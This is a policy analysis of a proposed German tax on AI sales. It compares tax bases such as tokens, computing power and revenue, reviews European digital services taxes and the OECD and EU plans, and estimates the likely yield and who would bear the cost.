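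AI companies have been willing to discuss such taxes but have committed to little. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) says taxes on tokens and computing power "deserve serious study" because they could fund programmes such as help for displaced workers, even though they would cut Anthropic's own revenue. It also mentions a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning to fund retraining and other support by taxing the AI revenue of companies with a very high stock market value. This is close to Wildberger's plan, but with a threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for new tax revenue if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, but its announcement named no rate or tax base. OpenAI suggested in April that governments raise taxes on capital gains and company profits, or explore new ones on automated labour.

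Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a more definite tax base, which is token use. He says his company, which is investing in AI features, would pay a 10% tax on the tokens it uses. *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* argues that displaced workers will need costly support, but that nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs or what help will work best, so the state should collect the money first. Wildberger, by contrast, started with a purpose for the tax but no tax base.

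Opponents doubt that tokens can be defined consistently enough to tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, asks in Bloomberg Government's report how anyone could identify one token when a computer can divide and rearrange data endlessly. Irwin and colleagues partly agree, noting that the same sentence has different token counts in different models and languages, and that companies could under-report tokens, including those a model produces while "reasoning" before it answers. They suggest that cloud companies check the counts, with a standard charge for each type of model as a fallback. There are still no reliable methods for doing either, so for now auditors would need access to the inner workings of the models. A tax on a percentage of revenue doesn't require counting tokens, which is a good reason for Germany to prefer it wherever there is a sale.

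### Taxing computing power

A compute tax would fall on the data centre or on the company that rents it. Computing time is easy to measure because cloud providers bill for it, and electricity use is even easier. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas would charge American data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and that she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. But electricity use doesn't show whether a data centre is running a chatbot or a payroll program, so the tax would also cover ordinary cloud computing.

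For Germany, the location of the computing matters more, because a German compute tax would apply to data centres in Frankfurt but not to those in Ireland or Iowa that also serve German customers. AI companies could avoid the tax by moving the work abroad, and Germany would then lose both the investment and the tax revenue. That is nearly the opposite of what Wildberger wanted, which was money from foreign sellers and more AI capacity in Germany.

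Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing compute for now for a similar reason, and compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would reconsider if AI systems ran companies on their own and consumed much of the economy's output. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that the capital behind AI is too small a tax base to raise much money and would shrink if governments taxed it.

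### Models that companies run themselves

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. If a machine builder runs one on its own computers, a tax on AI sales would raise nothing, because the company buys only chips and electricity. The tax would still apply to companies that host the same model for paying customers.

This gap is probably tolerable at a low rate. A company that spends €500,000 a year on model access would save €15,000 by escaping a 3% tax, too little to pay for servers and the staff to run them. At 10% it would save €50,000, which would give companies already considering their own servers another reason to buy them.

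Casar's bill is meant to close the gap. For downloadable models, the company that uses the model pays if it does so to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A tax inspector would have to establish why a company installed its software. If the company grew by a tenth without hiring anyone, the inspector would need to decide whether it had reduced its workforce costs or just had a good year. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* makes the related point that AI replaces workers in some cases and helps them in others, and often a single installation will do both.

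Irwin and colleagues want research into monitoring the hardware, including an international register of advanced chips. Such a register might be justified for safety reasons, but that much surveillance would be disproportionate for collecting €15,000 in tax from a machine builder.

### European suppliers

Mistral and Black Forest Labs would pay the tax on the models they sell but not on those they offer for download. A 3% tax would take the same share of each German sale from Mistral as from an American rival, but it could take a larger share of Mistral's worldwide turnover. If Mistral made a fifth of its sales in Germany, the tax would cost it 0.6% of that turnover. Microsoft, with about 4% of its turnover in Germany, would lose at most 0.12%.

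A high threshold would spare smaller suppliers, at least until they grew. Several European digital taxes apply only to groups with at least €750 million in worldwide turnover. But Mistral also sells through larger companies, including Microsoft, which has offered Mistral's models on its cloud since 2024. If the law taxed the reseller, sales of Mistral's models through Microsoft would be taxed even though Mistral's direct sales were exempt. A threshold would also not fully protect a German start-up that builds on OpenAI's model, because OpenAI could add the tax to its price.

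The Greens would decide who pays by type of company. *Grüne wollen Tech-Konzerne mit KI-Steuer belegen* (2026) reports that the AI tax they proposed in December is aimed at international technology groups. This leaves open whether "international" refers to where a group has its headquarters or where it has customers. Mistral could qualify under either definition.

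## Digital taxes in Germany and Europe as models

Several European countries already tax the turnover of large technology companies, and their laws specify many of the details Wildberger left open. But these digital services taxes mainly cover advertising and online marketplaces. For example, OpenAI would not owe the French tax on chatbot subscriptions it sells in France.

### How a digital services tax works

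Most of these taxes follow the European Commission's *Common system of a digital services tax* (2018), a directive proposed in March of that year. It would have placed a 3% tax on revenue from advertising targeted at users of a website or app, from fees for bringing users together (as Airbnb and Amazon's marketplace do), and from the sale of data about users. Revenue from anything else a company sold, such as shoes or software, would not have been taxed.

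A company would have paid only if its group had more than €750 million in worldwide turnover, from any kind of business, and more than €50 million in taxable revenue in the EU. Because the thresholds applied to the whole group, a company could not have avoided the tax by splitting itself up. A group that passed both thresholds would have owed 3% of all its taxable revenue, including the first €50 million. A large group with €49 million of taxable revenue would therefore have owed nothing, while one with €51 million would have owed €1.53 million.

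The tax would have gone to the country where the users were, even if the seller had no office there. According to International Tax Review's *EU digital tax will require changes to OECD transfer pricing guidelines*, companies would have located users by their IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Suppose a group earned €100 million from advertising in the EU and showed its ads two billion times, including 400 million times in Germany. Germany could have taxed €20 million of that revenue at 3%, receiving €600,000. Each country's share would have depended on the number of times ads were shown there, not on their price, although advertisers may pay more to reach a German than a Bulgarian.

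The company calculates the tax itself once a year, on turnover excluding VAT. BILL, a site that summarises legislation, describes a "one-stop shop" for returns and payments, similar to the one foreign sellers already use for VAT.

A company could also deduct the tax as a business cost, but not subtract it from its corporate tax bill. If an Irish company taxed at 15% paid €3 million in digital tax, its Irish tax would fall by €450,000. Ireland would thus have lost revenue because of a tax whose proceeds went mostly to countries with more users.

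The Commission chose these three services because it believed that users help to create their value. For the same reason, it excluded the supply of digital content, since someone who pays to stream a film buys a finished product. Paying for a chatbot subscription is much more like paying to stream a film than like using Airbnb.

### Why the 2018 proposal failed

The Commission intended the tax as an interim measure until governments agreed on a lasting solution, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Commission's proposals for fair taxation of the digital economy*. It proposed that solution on the same day. Under the second plan, a company could have owed ordinary profit tax in a country where it had no office if it had €7 million in turnover, 100,000 users or 3,000 business users there, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Publication of EC proposal on taxation of significant digital presence*.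 OpenAI would easily meet this test in Germany, but would owe nothing in years when it made a loss.

EU governments decide on tax unanimously. The European Parliament gives only a non-binding opinion, as its *Common system of a digital services tax* (2018) notes. Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland opposed the turnover tax. Ireland worried about the technology groups based there. The Nordic countries objected to taxing sales instead of profits and feared the precedent for small exporting economies.

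Germany did a good deal to weaken the proposed EU tax, though it did not veto it. Olaf Scholz, then finance minister, was slow to support France, partly because the German government feared American tariffs on German cars. In December 2018 he and his French counterpart, Bruno Le Maire, offered a compromise that covered only advertising and would start in 2021 if there was no worldwide agreement by then. The four countries opposed to the tax did not accept the compromise, and in March 2019 finance ministers gave up on an EU-wide tax. France passed its own that summer.

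Germany did not follow with a national digital tax. According to the far-right AfD's account in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses* (2026), the parliament of 2017 to 2021 discussed one but soon dropped it, because Germany would have lost more from other countries' countermeasures than the tax brought in. The AfD opposes all new taxes, so its account is hardly neutral, but it is consistent with Scholz's caution in Brussels.

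### Five national taxes

France, Italy and Spain copied most of the Commission's design. Austria and the United Kingdom wrote narrower lists of services.

| Country | Rate | Taxed services | Thresholds | Annual yield | Developments in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | Targeted advertising, marketplaces and other platforms, user data | €750 million worldwide, €25 million in France | About €750 million (2024) | National Assembly voted for 6% in October 2025, but the bill failed in November |
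| Italy | 3% | Same three groups | €750 million worldwide | About €450 million (2024) | Threshold of €5.5 million for sales in Italy abolished from 2025 |
| Spain | 3% | Same three groups | €750 million worldwide, €3 million in Spain | Over €300 million (2024) | No change to rate or thresholds in 2025 |
| Austria | 5% | Online advertising only | €750 million worldwide, €25 million in Austria | About €120 million (2024) | No change to rate or thresholds in 2025 |
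| United Kingdom | 2% | Search engines, social media, online marketplaces | £500 million worldwide from these services, £25 million from UK users | About £800 million (2024–25) | Tax survived the May 2025 trade deal with the United States |

The United Kingdom has the lowest rate but raises the most revenue, so market size matters more than a percentage point on the rate. France collects about €11 per inhabitant a year and Austria about €13, although Austria taxes only advertising. At similar amounts per inhabitant, Germany would raise roughly €1 billion a year.

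Almost none of that would come from selling AI. All five countries wrote their laws before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The next table shows how the wording of these laws applies to AI companies that pass the thresholds.

| Country | Paid chatbot subscription | Model access for other companies | Advertising in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Italy, Spain | No | No | Yes, if targeted |
| Austria | No | No | Yes |
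| United Kingdom | Only if the chatbot counts as a search engine | No | Only if the chatbot counts as a search engine |

Unlike the others, the British tax applies to everything a company earns from a search engine, including subscription fees. A chatbot that searches the web and reports what it finds does much the same job as a search engine, but one that only answers from its training does not, and many products do both. The tax office could face a similar but smaller problem with the office subscription and its assistant.

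Commissions on purchases through a chatbot would probably count as platform revenue in France, Italy and Spain, because the operator connects a buyer with a seller. Austria's digital tax would not cover them.

Under these taxes, tax offices don't have to decide how much advertising revenue is due to AI, which is one of the harder questions about AI and advertising. France, for example, taxes a targeted advertisement on Google's results page whether a person, an ordinary program or a language model wrote the text above it.

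### Weimer's platform levy

Germany's current plan comes from the 2025 coalition agreement between the CDU, the CSU and the SPD. According to a Bundestag paper, the parties promised to examine a levy on online platforms that use media content, with the proceeds going to the German media. Wolfram Weimer, the federal commissioner for culture, soon called for a rate of 10% and looked to Austria as a model. Austria, however, charges 5% and, according to another Bundestag paper, regards its levy as a transitional solution.

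Weimer cannot introduce the levy himself, and few people in his own camp supported it. In 2025 Katherina Reiche, the CDU economy minister, called the debate counterproductive while the EU was negotiating with Washington over tariffs, according to heise online's *Digital tax push hit*. According to heise online's *Weimer wants to continue taxing digital platforms*, the government's answer to a question from the Greens that August did little to clarify what the levy would look like.

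Schleswig-Holstein brought a resolution to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, for its session on 19 December 2025, according to the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2025). In its resolution (2025), the Bundesrat asked for a draft law soon, preferably for a special levy instead of a tax. In German law, a special levy is a charge on a defined group for a purpose linked to that group. The states wanted to spend the money on media diversity, especially local news.

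In June 2026 the Bundestag's finance committee still had no draft law or outline from the government. It debated a Green motion for a national digital tax of 10% that would apply until a European or international solution came into force. The tax would have covered groups with at least €750 million in worldwide turnover and €50 million in Germany from the services listed in the motion. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted against the motion, and the Greens and the Left Party voted for it.

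The SPD agreed with the aim but wanted a tax limited to very large companies and coordinated with other countries. The CDU/CSU had legal objections and doubted that the technology groups would bear the cost themselves. It preferred to wait for Weimer's findings. The Left said it was by now pathetic ("kläglich") to refer to a levy nobody had yet drafted, and wanted the tax to start at €250 million in worldwide turnover.

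The Green motion is the most useful of these German plans for Wildberger's purpose, because it would also have taxed cloud infrastructure. Many companies reach AI models through cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, so the tax might have covered part of their spending on model access. It would probably not have covered a chatbot subscription bought directly from OpenAI.

The Greens' argument for their rate is weaker. They told the committee that American technology groups pay only 3.4% tax on their profits in Germany, against an average of 28.6% for companies there. But Microsoft owes tax equal to about a third of the profit it reports in Germany. The 3.4% figure makes sense only if it counts profits booked elsewhere as German, and whether they should count is the point in dispute. The Greens were also unclear about what they wanted to tax. Their motion describes a tax on turnover,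 but in committee they described a tax on profits that Germany could levy within its corporate tax law.

Weimer's plan has made little progress since. In October 2026, *Digitalsteuer über drei Ecken* (Rudl, 2026) reported that it had produced no result. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (Rudl, 2026) quotes a spokeswoman for Weimer as saying on 2 December that the review and talks within the government were still under way. A year and a half after the proposal, the only firm detail is the 10% rate. Applied to the Austrian tax base and scaled to Germany's population, that rate would raise just over €2 billion a year if advertisers did not change their behaviour.

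Weimer's levy might still apply to AI companies on other grounds. Chatbots are trained on newspaper articles and often use them in their answers, so an operator could plausibly count as a platform that "uses media content". That would make it easier to justify charging OpenAI to support newspapers than to retrain bank clerks. But the money would go to publishers, so Wildberger would have to find another source of funding for retraining.

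The digital industry association BVDW opposes the levy partly because it sees hardly any difference left between digital and other business models. This is less of a problem for advertising than BVDW suggests, because Austria taxes a service and doesn't have to decide whether the seller is a "digital company". BVDW also predicts in its *Positionspapier zur Einführung einer Digitalabgabe* (2026) that a turnover levy would increasingly fall on European companies too, which seems right, at least for large ones. It would prefer an internationally agreed tax on profits through the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that has led the negotiations on one.

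### The stalled OECD plan

The OECD plan known as Pillar One, agreed in 2021, was meant to replace national digital taxes. It covers groups with more than €20 billion in turnover. Countries where these groups have customers could tax a quarter of their profit above a 10% margin, with that quarter divided among the countries in proportion to sales.

Microsoft's profit above the 10% margin was about $95 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Germany accounts for 4% of sales, so its share of a quarter of that profit is the roughly $1 billion already mentioned. Taxing that share at German rates would raise about $300 million a year, more than the $221 million in tax that Microsoft reported as due in Germany for fiscal 2025.

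Unlike a digital services tax, the plan covers software subscriptions, cloud services and AI, because it is based on a group's total profit. Nobody has to decide which part of a subscription is AI. The countries that now tax the profit would give up part of their claim, so the group would not pay tax on it twice. But the plan would not have applied to OpenAI in 2025, which made no profit and was below the turnover threshold.

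The treaty needs ratification by at least 30 countries that together hold 600 of 999 points, which the draft allocates according to where the affected groups have their headquarters. The United States has 486 points, so the treaty cannot take effect without it, since all other countries together have only 513. The negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline, and President Trump declared on his first day back in office in January 2025 that the agreement had no force in the United States.

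BVDW's preference for an OECD solution is therefore reasonable as tax policy but of little use to a German minister who wants money this decade. In 2021 the Commission postponed a new digital levy to avoid endangering the OECD talks, and five years later Europe has neither the levy nor an OECD solution.

### The EU's new plan

The EU returned to the subject because it needs money for its 2028–2034 budget. In 2025 the Commission proposed CORE, a flat yearly charge on large companies, instead of a digital tax. Any company with more than €100 million in net turnover would have paid between €100,000 and €750,000, depending on its size. The charge would have been about 0.1% of turnover for the smallest of these companies and less than 0.001% for a group with a turnover of €100 billion.

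CORE would have applied to AI companies as well as supermarkets and steelworks. The German government and many others opposed it. Christoph Trautvetter of the German tax justice network, who wants technology companies to pay more, told Rudl that CORE was badly designed and rightly had no chance.

On 21 November 2026, António Costa, the president of the European Council, presented a compromise, according to the European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026). The compromise replaces CORE with something very close to the 2018 tax. Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* quotes a draft with a yearly contribution of 3% of net turnover from online advertising, digital intermediation and user-generated data. The compromise also restores the thresholds of €750 million and €50 million. The package includes charges on crypto transactions and tobacco too, according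 to BRF's *Neue EU-Digitalsteuer soll Streit um Haushalt entschärfen*.

Costa expects the digital tax to raise about €5 billion a year, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue EU-Digitalsteuer soll Streit um Haushalt entschärfen* (2026). This is believable because France, with about 15% of the EU's population, raises €750 million from a similar tax, which scales up to €5 billion for the whole EU. Over seven years, the EU tax would cover about 2% of Costa's €1.78 trillion budget.

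The tax may have a better chance than in 2018 because Germany has apparently changed its position. Rudl cites a Politico report that Berlin was open to the idea in the recent talks. This is partly because Germany pays close to a quarter of national contributions to the EU budget, so it would save more than €1 billion a year if the tax replaced €5 billion of them. The American midterm elections may also have reduced the fear of new tariffs, according to Siegfried Mureșan, one of the European Parliament's budget negotiators.

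After the leaders discussed the package on 26 November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). Any country can veto it, however. A day later Chancellor Friedrich Merz left the summit early because he found the overall budget too large. Sweden is sceptical of new taxes, and Ireland has promised to oppose this one. Its EU affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, argued that damaging companies' ability to compete and employ people would be "self-defeating", as Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026) reports. The German digital association Bitkom also rejected the tax in its *Digitalsteuer belastet Europas Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026).

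If all 27 countries accept the package, they will only have agreed to start work on a directive, with a deal in 2027 if possible. France, Italy and Spain would also have to decide what happens to their own taxes. France now keeps the €750 million from its tax, so it has less reason than Germany to send the money to Brussels.

### What an AI revenue tax could copy

The two thresholds would fit an AI revenue tax well, but the effect of the worldwide one depends on which revenue it counts. The Commission's version counts all revenue, so Siemens, which sells AI software for factories, would exceed €750 million because of its trains and medical scanners. It would owe tax on its AI sales as soon as those passed the national threshold. The British version counts only worldwide revenue from the taxed services, so it would spare an industrial group with a small AI business.

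Germany could also copy the British allowance, which exempts every taxpayer's first £25 million of revenue from UK users. With a similar allowance of €25 million, a seller with €26 million in German AI revenue would owe 3% of €1 million, or €30,000. If €25 million were instead a threshold above which all revenue was taxed, the seller would owe €780,000 and have a strong reason to keep its revenue below the threshold.

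Britain also lets groups with low margins choose a different calculation, in which the tax is 80% of their profit margin on the service multiplied by their taxable revenue. With a margin of 1% they pay 0.8% instead of 2%, and with a loss they pay nothing. A similar rule in Germany would protect growing European suppliers, but it could also have exempted OpenAI in 2025, which would defeat one of the main purposes of taxing turnover instead of profit.

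The rules for locating users would need more work. An IP address is good enough for locating someone who sees an advertisement or uses a chatbot privately, but it can give the wrong country for model access, because the request often comes from a server. If a German insurer runs its software in a Dublin data centre, its requests appear to come from Ireland. The customer's billing address, which sellers already use for VAT, would be a better starting point, although a corporate group can still buy its licences through a subsidiary abroad.

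Germany could not simply copy the list of taxed services, unlike the other parts of the tax. It could add a fourth item, such as fees for access to general-purpose AI models, and ask for the same addition when the EU negotiates its directive in 2027. But the case for taxing the other three items is that users help create their value, and that argument is weak for business use of AI. Germany would need another reason to tax a ChatGPT subscription but not Netflix or an accounting program. Wildberger argues that AI sellers profit from a change that forces other people to retrain, which would at least explain why AI is treated differently.

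A national tax would also let Germany spend the money on that retraining. An AI levy within Costa's tax would be harder to avoid than a national one and would spare companies from dealing with 27 different definitions, but the proceeds would go into the EU budget, where farmers, poorer regions and Ukraine are already competing for money.

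## What the tax could raise and who would bear it

A 3% tax on AI sales in Germany would currently raise about €50 million to €250 million a year, depending mostly on how much software counts as AI. Sellers would probably pass a good part of it on to their customers.

### AI sales in Germany

The yield follows from a short formula:

Yield = tax rate × (German AI sales − sales below the threshold − sales lost to higher prices or avoidance)

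Parliament would set the rate and the threshold, but German AI sales are harder to estimate. Bitkom's *Digitalbranche zeigt sich weiterhin stabil* (2026) has the best published figure, a forecast of €3.1 billion in AI platform sales for 2026, 75.8% more than in 2025. Bitkom's *Halbjahres-Konjunktur in der Digitalbranche 2026* (2026) notes that this is only part of the market because AI also drives sales of other software, services and infrastructure. The figure probably leaves out much of what customers pay for office software subscriptions with a built-in AI assistant.

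It is also less reliable than it looks. Bitkom had earlier forecast €4.1 billion for 2026, with slower growth of 61%, according to Particle.news' *Bitkom Sees Germany's ITK Market Reaching €245 Billion in 2026*. Bitkom must therefore have lowered its figure for 2025 as well, from about €2.5 billion to less than €1.8 billion.

The developers' revenues are a check on Bitkom's figure. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Sacra's investor-data page *Anthropic* estimates Anthropic's at $80 billion at the end of October. Germany accounts for 3.2% of ChatGPT use, according to web traffic data in The Decoder's *ChatGPT paid subscriptions reportedly stall in Europe*, and accounted for between 2.1% and 2.6% of Claude use in 2025, according to Wanyoike's *Where people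 use Claude AI the most* (2026). If revenue were proportional to use, OpenAI would earn $1.6 billion a year in Germany and Anthropic about $1.9 billion, which together is about €3 billion at $1.15 to the euro. This matches Bitkom's figure partly by luck, since Bitkom includes all suppliers but counts sales over a whole calendar year, and sales were much lower at the start of it.

Use is a poor guide to revenue, though. Anthropic's *Geography* puts the United States at 21.6% of Claude use, but the country provided about two thirds of the company's 2025 revenue, according to a Chinese news report on its stock market filing, 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If Germans paid only as much for the same use as the average customer outside America, Germany's share of Anthropic's revenue would be about 1%, and the total for both companies would fall to about €2 billion.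 Germans probably pay more than that average, which includes much poorer countries. For ChatGPT, use may understate Germany's share of revenue, because Germany was among the top three markets for paying subscribers in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Here's how Germans use ChatGPT according to OpenAI*.

Private customers account for perhaps a third of the €3 billion. Bitkom's *Zahlungsbereitschaft für KI hat sich erhöht* (2026) reports a survey of 1,003 people, of whom 579 used AI. Of these users, 13% paid for it, spending an average of €20 a month. Scaled to the roughly 71 million people in Germany aged 16 or over, this suggests 5.3 million paying users who spend €1.3 billion a year, or €1.1 billion before VAT. The survey included only about 75 paying users, so the true amount could easily be a quarter higher or lower.

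### The yield at different rates

The table uses three estimates of German AI sales. The first two are the €2 billion and €3 billion given above. The third, €10 billion, applies if the law also taxes AI inside other software. It adds sales of the AI platforms to a fifth of the €42.5 billion that Bitkom expects for cloud software, then subtracts some because the two probably overlap.

The calculation uses two guessed numbers. It assumes that the threshold exempts 10% of sales and that each percentage point of tax reduces the remaining sales by 2%, as customers move to free or exempt products or buy their licences abroad.

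| Tax rate | Sales of €2 billion | Sales of €3 billion | Sales of €10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €35 million | €52 million | €173 million |
| 3% | €51 million | €76 million | €254 million |
| 5% | €81 million | €122 million | €405 million |
| 10% | €144 million | €216 million | €720 million |

The federal government takes in roughly €390 billion a year in taxes. A 3% tax on €3 billion of sales would add 0.02% to that, and even the largest amount in the table would add less than 0.2%. A French-style tax on advertising and platforms might raise over ten times the €76 million.

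To raise €1 billion a year at 3%, Germany would need about €39 billion in annual AI sales, nearly as much as it now spends on all cloud software. Sales of AI platforms would pass that level in 2031 if they kept growing by 75.8% a year, or in 2036 if they grew by 30% a year. Because the tax would raise little now, Wildberger's preference for waiting until the growth has arrived is easier to defend for the tax than for the retraining.

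Nobody knows which growth rate is more accurate. OpenAI's annual revenue pace has not changed since September, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing by 144% the quarter before. The Decoder cites a Deutsche Bank report that the number of paying ChatGPT users in Europe had stopped growing in May 2025. But Bitkom found that the share of German AI users who pay for AI products rose from 8% to 13% in the year to early 2026, so either ChatGPT's growth resumed or people were paying other suppliers.

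### Profit margins

The company with €100 million of German sales would owe €3 million under a 3% tax, more than twelve times the €0.24 million it pays in German profit tax today. How heavy that burden is depends on the company's margin, the share of sales left as profit. The tax takes a share of profit equal to the tax rate divided by the margin.

| Margin before the tax | Profit on €100 million of sales | Share of profit taken by €3 million | Profit after the tax |
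|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | €40 million | 7.5% | €37 million |
| 15% | €15 million | 20% | €12 million |
| 10% | €10 million | 30% | €7 million |
| 3% | €3 million | 100% | nothing |
| −109% | loss of €109 million | no profit to take | loss of €112 million |

The last row uses OpenAI's margin. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). If its German business had the same margin, OpenAI would still owe the tax and would have to pay it with investors' money. But the tax would add less than 3% to the loss, so it would hardly affect whether the company survives.

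The 15% row shows Anthropic's adjusted margin in the same quarter, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). This margin excludes pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, or 3.3% of revenue. In the second quarter it had made an operating profit of about 8.4% of revenue, and a 3% tax would have taken more than a third of that profit.

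The British relief for low margins caps the tax at 80% of the margin. If Germany copied it, Anthropic's tax bill would depend entirely on how the law treated shares and donations. Anthropic would pay the full 3% on the adjusted figure, since the cap would be 12% of sales, but nothing on the unadjusted figure.

A German tax would be small for the large developers. At 3%, Anthropic would owe about $56 million a year, or 0.07% of its worldwide turnover, on German sales of $1.9 billion.

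### When sellers raise their prices

Pass-through is the share of a tax that sellers recover from customers through higher prices. To recover all of a 3% turnover tax, a seller has to raise its price by 3.1%, because the tax also applies to the increase. A subscription that costs €20 before VAT would then cost €20.62, and the price including VAT would rise by 74 cents to €24.54.

Raising the price that far may not be profitable. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* suggests that digital companies could bear more of such a tax than ordinary sellers because an additional sale costs them little. For example, a seller with no competitors and no cost for serving another customer would already charge the price that brings in the most revenue. That price would still be the best one if the state took 3% of the revenue, because a higher price would drive away enough customers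 to reduce revenue.

This argument fits AI poorly because every answer uses computing power. Suppose that serving a subscriber costs €10 a month and the seller charges €25. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a 3% tax would raise the most profitable price to about €25.15. Customers would pay about 15 cents more, roughly a fifth of the 75-cent tax, and the seller would bear the rest.

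Competition, often given as another reason why prices would not rise, protects customers only if they can switch to something untaxed, such as a free version, an exempt start-up's product or a model they run themselves. Where many sellers barely cover their costs, none can absorb the tax for long, so the price rises by the full 3.1%.

AI developers are cutting prices to win customers. Price cuts and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, and Dina reports that "aggressive price cuts" helped OpenAI to grow. A company competing for market share might absorb a 3% tax for a year or two, at its shareholders' expense, but it would have less reason to do so once competition eased.

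Resellers would have to raise their prices more than other sellers, because the tax builds up along the supply chain. The start-up from the earlier example has €10 million in sales and buys model access for €4 million. If its supplier passes on the whole tax, that access would cost €124,000 more. The start-up would also owe about €300,000 in tax itself. To keep its profit of €1 million, it would have to raise its prices by 4.4%, while a group that builds its own model would need an increase of only 3.1%. Even if a threshold exempted the start-up, the supplier's price increase would still cost it 12% of its profit.

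Higher prices also change what the state receives. If the company with €100 million in sales passed on all of its €3 million AI tax, private customers would pay €1.2 million of it, plus about €0.23 million in additional VAT. Business customers would pay the other €1.8 million and deduct it as a cost, which would lower their profit taxes by about €0.54 million. Germany's net revenue would be €2.7 million. Municipalities would lose part of the profit tax and get nothing from a federal AI tax.

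### Evidence from existing digital taxes

Several large companies passed digital taxes on to their customers. IT Pro's *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax* reports that Google introduced a surcharge for advertising in the United Kingdom and one of 5% in Austria, matching the Austrian tax rate. Amazon raised a range of seller fees in Britain by 2% in September 2020, so a seller who had paid a £15 fee on a £100 sale now paid £15.30. Amazon also passed on the French tax, according to the Tax Foundation. eBay decided not to charge its British sellers more.

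In *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax?*, Bunn treats Amazon's fee increase as proof that the companies a tax targets need not bear its cost. His employer, the Tax Foundation, campaigns against these taxes, but Amazon's fee schedule supports him here. Google's surcharge is weaker evidence because Google sells much of its advertising by auction. An advertiser willing to pay €1 for a click can bid 95 cents when Google adds a 5% surcharge. The surcharge appears on the bill, but the lower bid offsets most of what Google gains from it. AI subscriptions have list prices, so customers couldn't offset a surcharge by bidding less.

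The most pessimistic estimate is a 2019 forecast, made before companies had paid the French tax. Deloitte's French tax practice produced it for a technology industry association, which had an interest in the result. Deloitte calculated that the targeted companies would bear only 5% of the tax, consumers 55%, and businesses that use the platforms 40%.

University economists Muddasani and Langenmayr (2025) have since studied actual prices in *Navigating the Amazon*, examining the fees Amazon charges sellers in response to digital taxes and the prices shoppers pay. On average, Amazon raised its fees by roughly half the tax, and sellers passed most of this increase on to shoppers. Muddasani and Langenmayr conclude that large digital companies bear "only a small part of the tax burden". That is surprising, because a fee increase of half the tax would seem to leave Amazon bearing the other half.

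Sellers may also absorb more than Muddasani and Langenmayr found. In *Incidence of Platform Fees*, Tsai (2021) studied two Amazon fee increases unrelated to a digital tax. The increases affected only some products, so Tsai compared price changes for those products with changes for the rest, and found that sellers passed about 45% of the fees on to consumers. If Amazon passes on half of a tax and its sellers pass on 45% of that, shoppers pay about €22 of every €100 in tax, sellers €28 and Amazon €50.

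Facebook seems to have responded to taxes in a less visible way. *Global spillovers of taxation in the online advertising market* finds that the corporate tax rate in several countries had a sizeable effect on advertising prices there, with further effects in other countries. Its explanation is that users tolerate only so many advertisements, so Facebook offers fewer to advertisers in high-tax countries. An AI developer short of computing power could likewise serve German customers last, though a 3% tax would hardly justify annoying them.

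AI has higher running costs than a marketplace, which should increase pass-through to customers, but AI sellers are still giving discounts to gain customers, which should reduce it. A reasonable guess is that customers would bear half or somewhat more of a German AI tax, and their share would probably rise as the market settled.

### Smaller firms and the spread of AI

*Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (Kipper, 2026) reports warnings from experts that an AI tax would threaten small and medium-sized companies and stifle Germany's competitiveness. Many companies would notice a price rise. Bitkom (2026) found that 41% of companies with at least 20 employees use AI, up from 17% a year earlier. In a survey by the chambers of industry and commerce (DIHK, *Künstliche Intelligenz, Souveränität und Resilienz*, 2026), most companies considered themselves largely or completely dependent on their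 suppliers in every category of digital technology except machine software.

Customers' dependence on AI suppliers does not by itself show that a tax would raise prices, because a supplier that could charge 3% more without losing customers would already have good reason to do so. A new tax might still make increases easier by giving all suppliers the same excuse at the same time. Large customers could negotiate, as Anthropic's contract discounts suggest, while a small firm that pays by credit card is charged the list price. Smaller firms would therefore probably bear more of the tax for each euro they spend on AI.

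A 3% tax would add very little to most firms' bills. A firm with 20 licences at €20 a month would pay less than €150 more a year, even if its supplier passed on the full tax. A machine builder that spends €500,000 a year on model access would pay about €15,000 more. With a turnover of €100 million, that is 0.015% of turnover, too little to make it lose an order to an Austrian competitor. Only the start-ups that resell models have a real grievance, and letting them deduct the tax their supplier has already paid would remove most of it.

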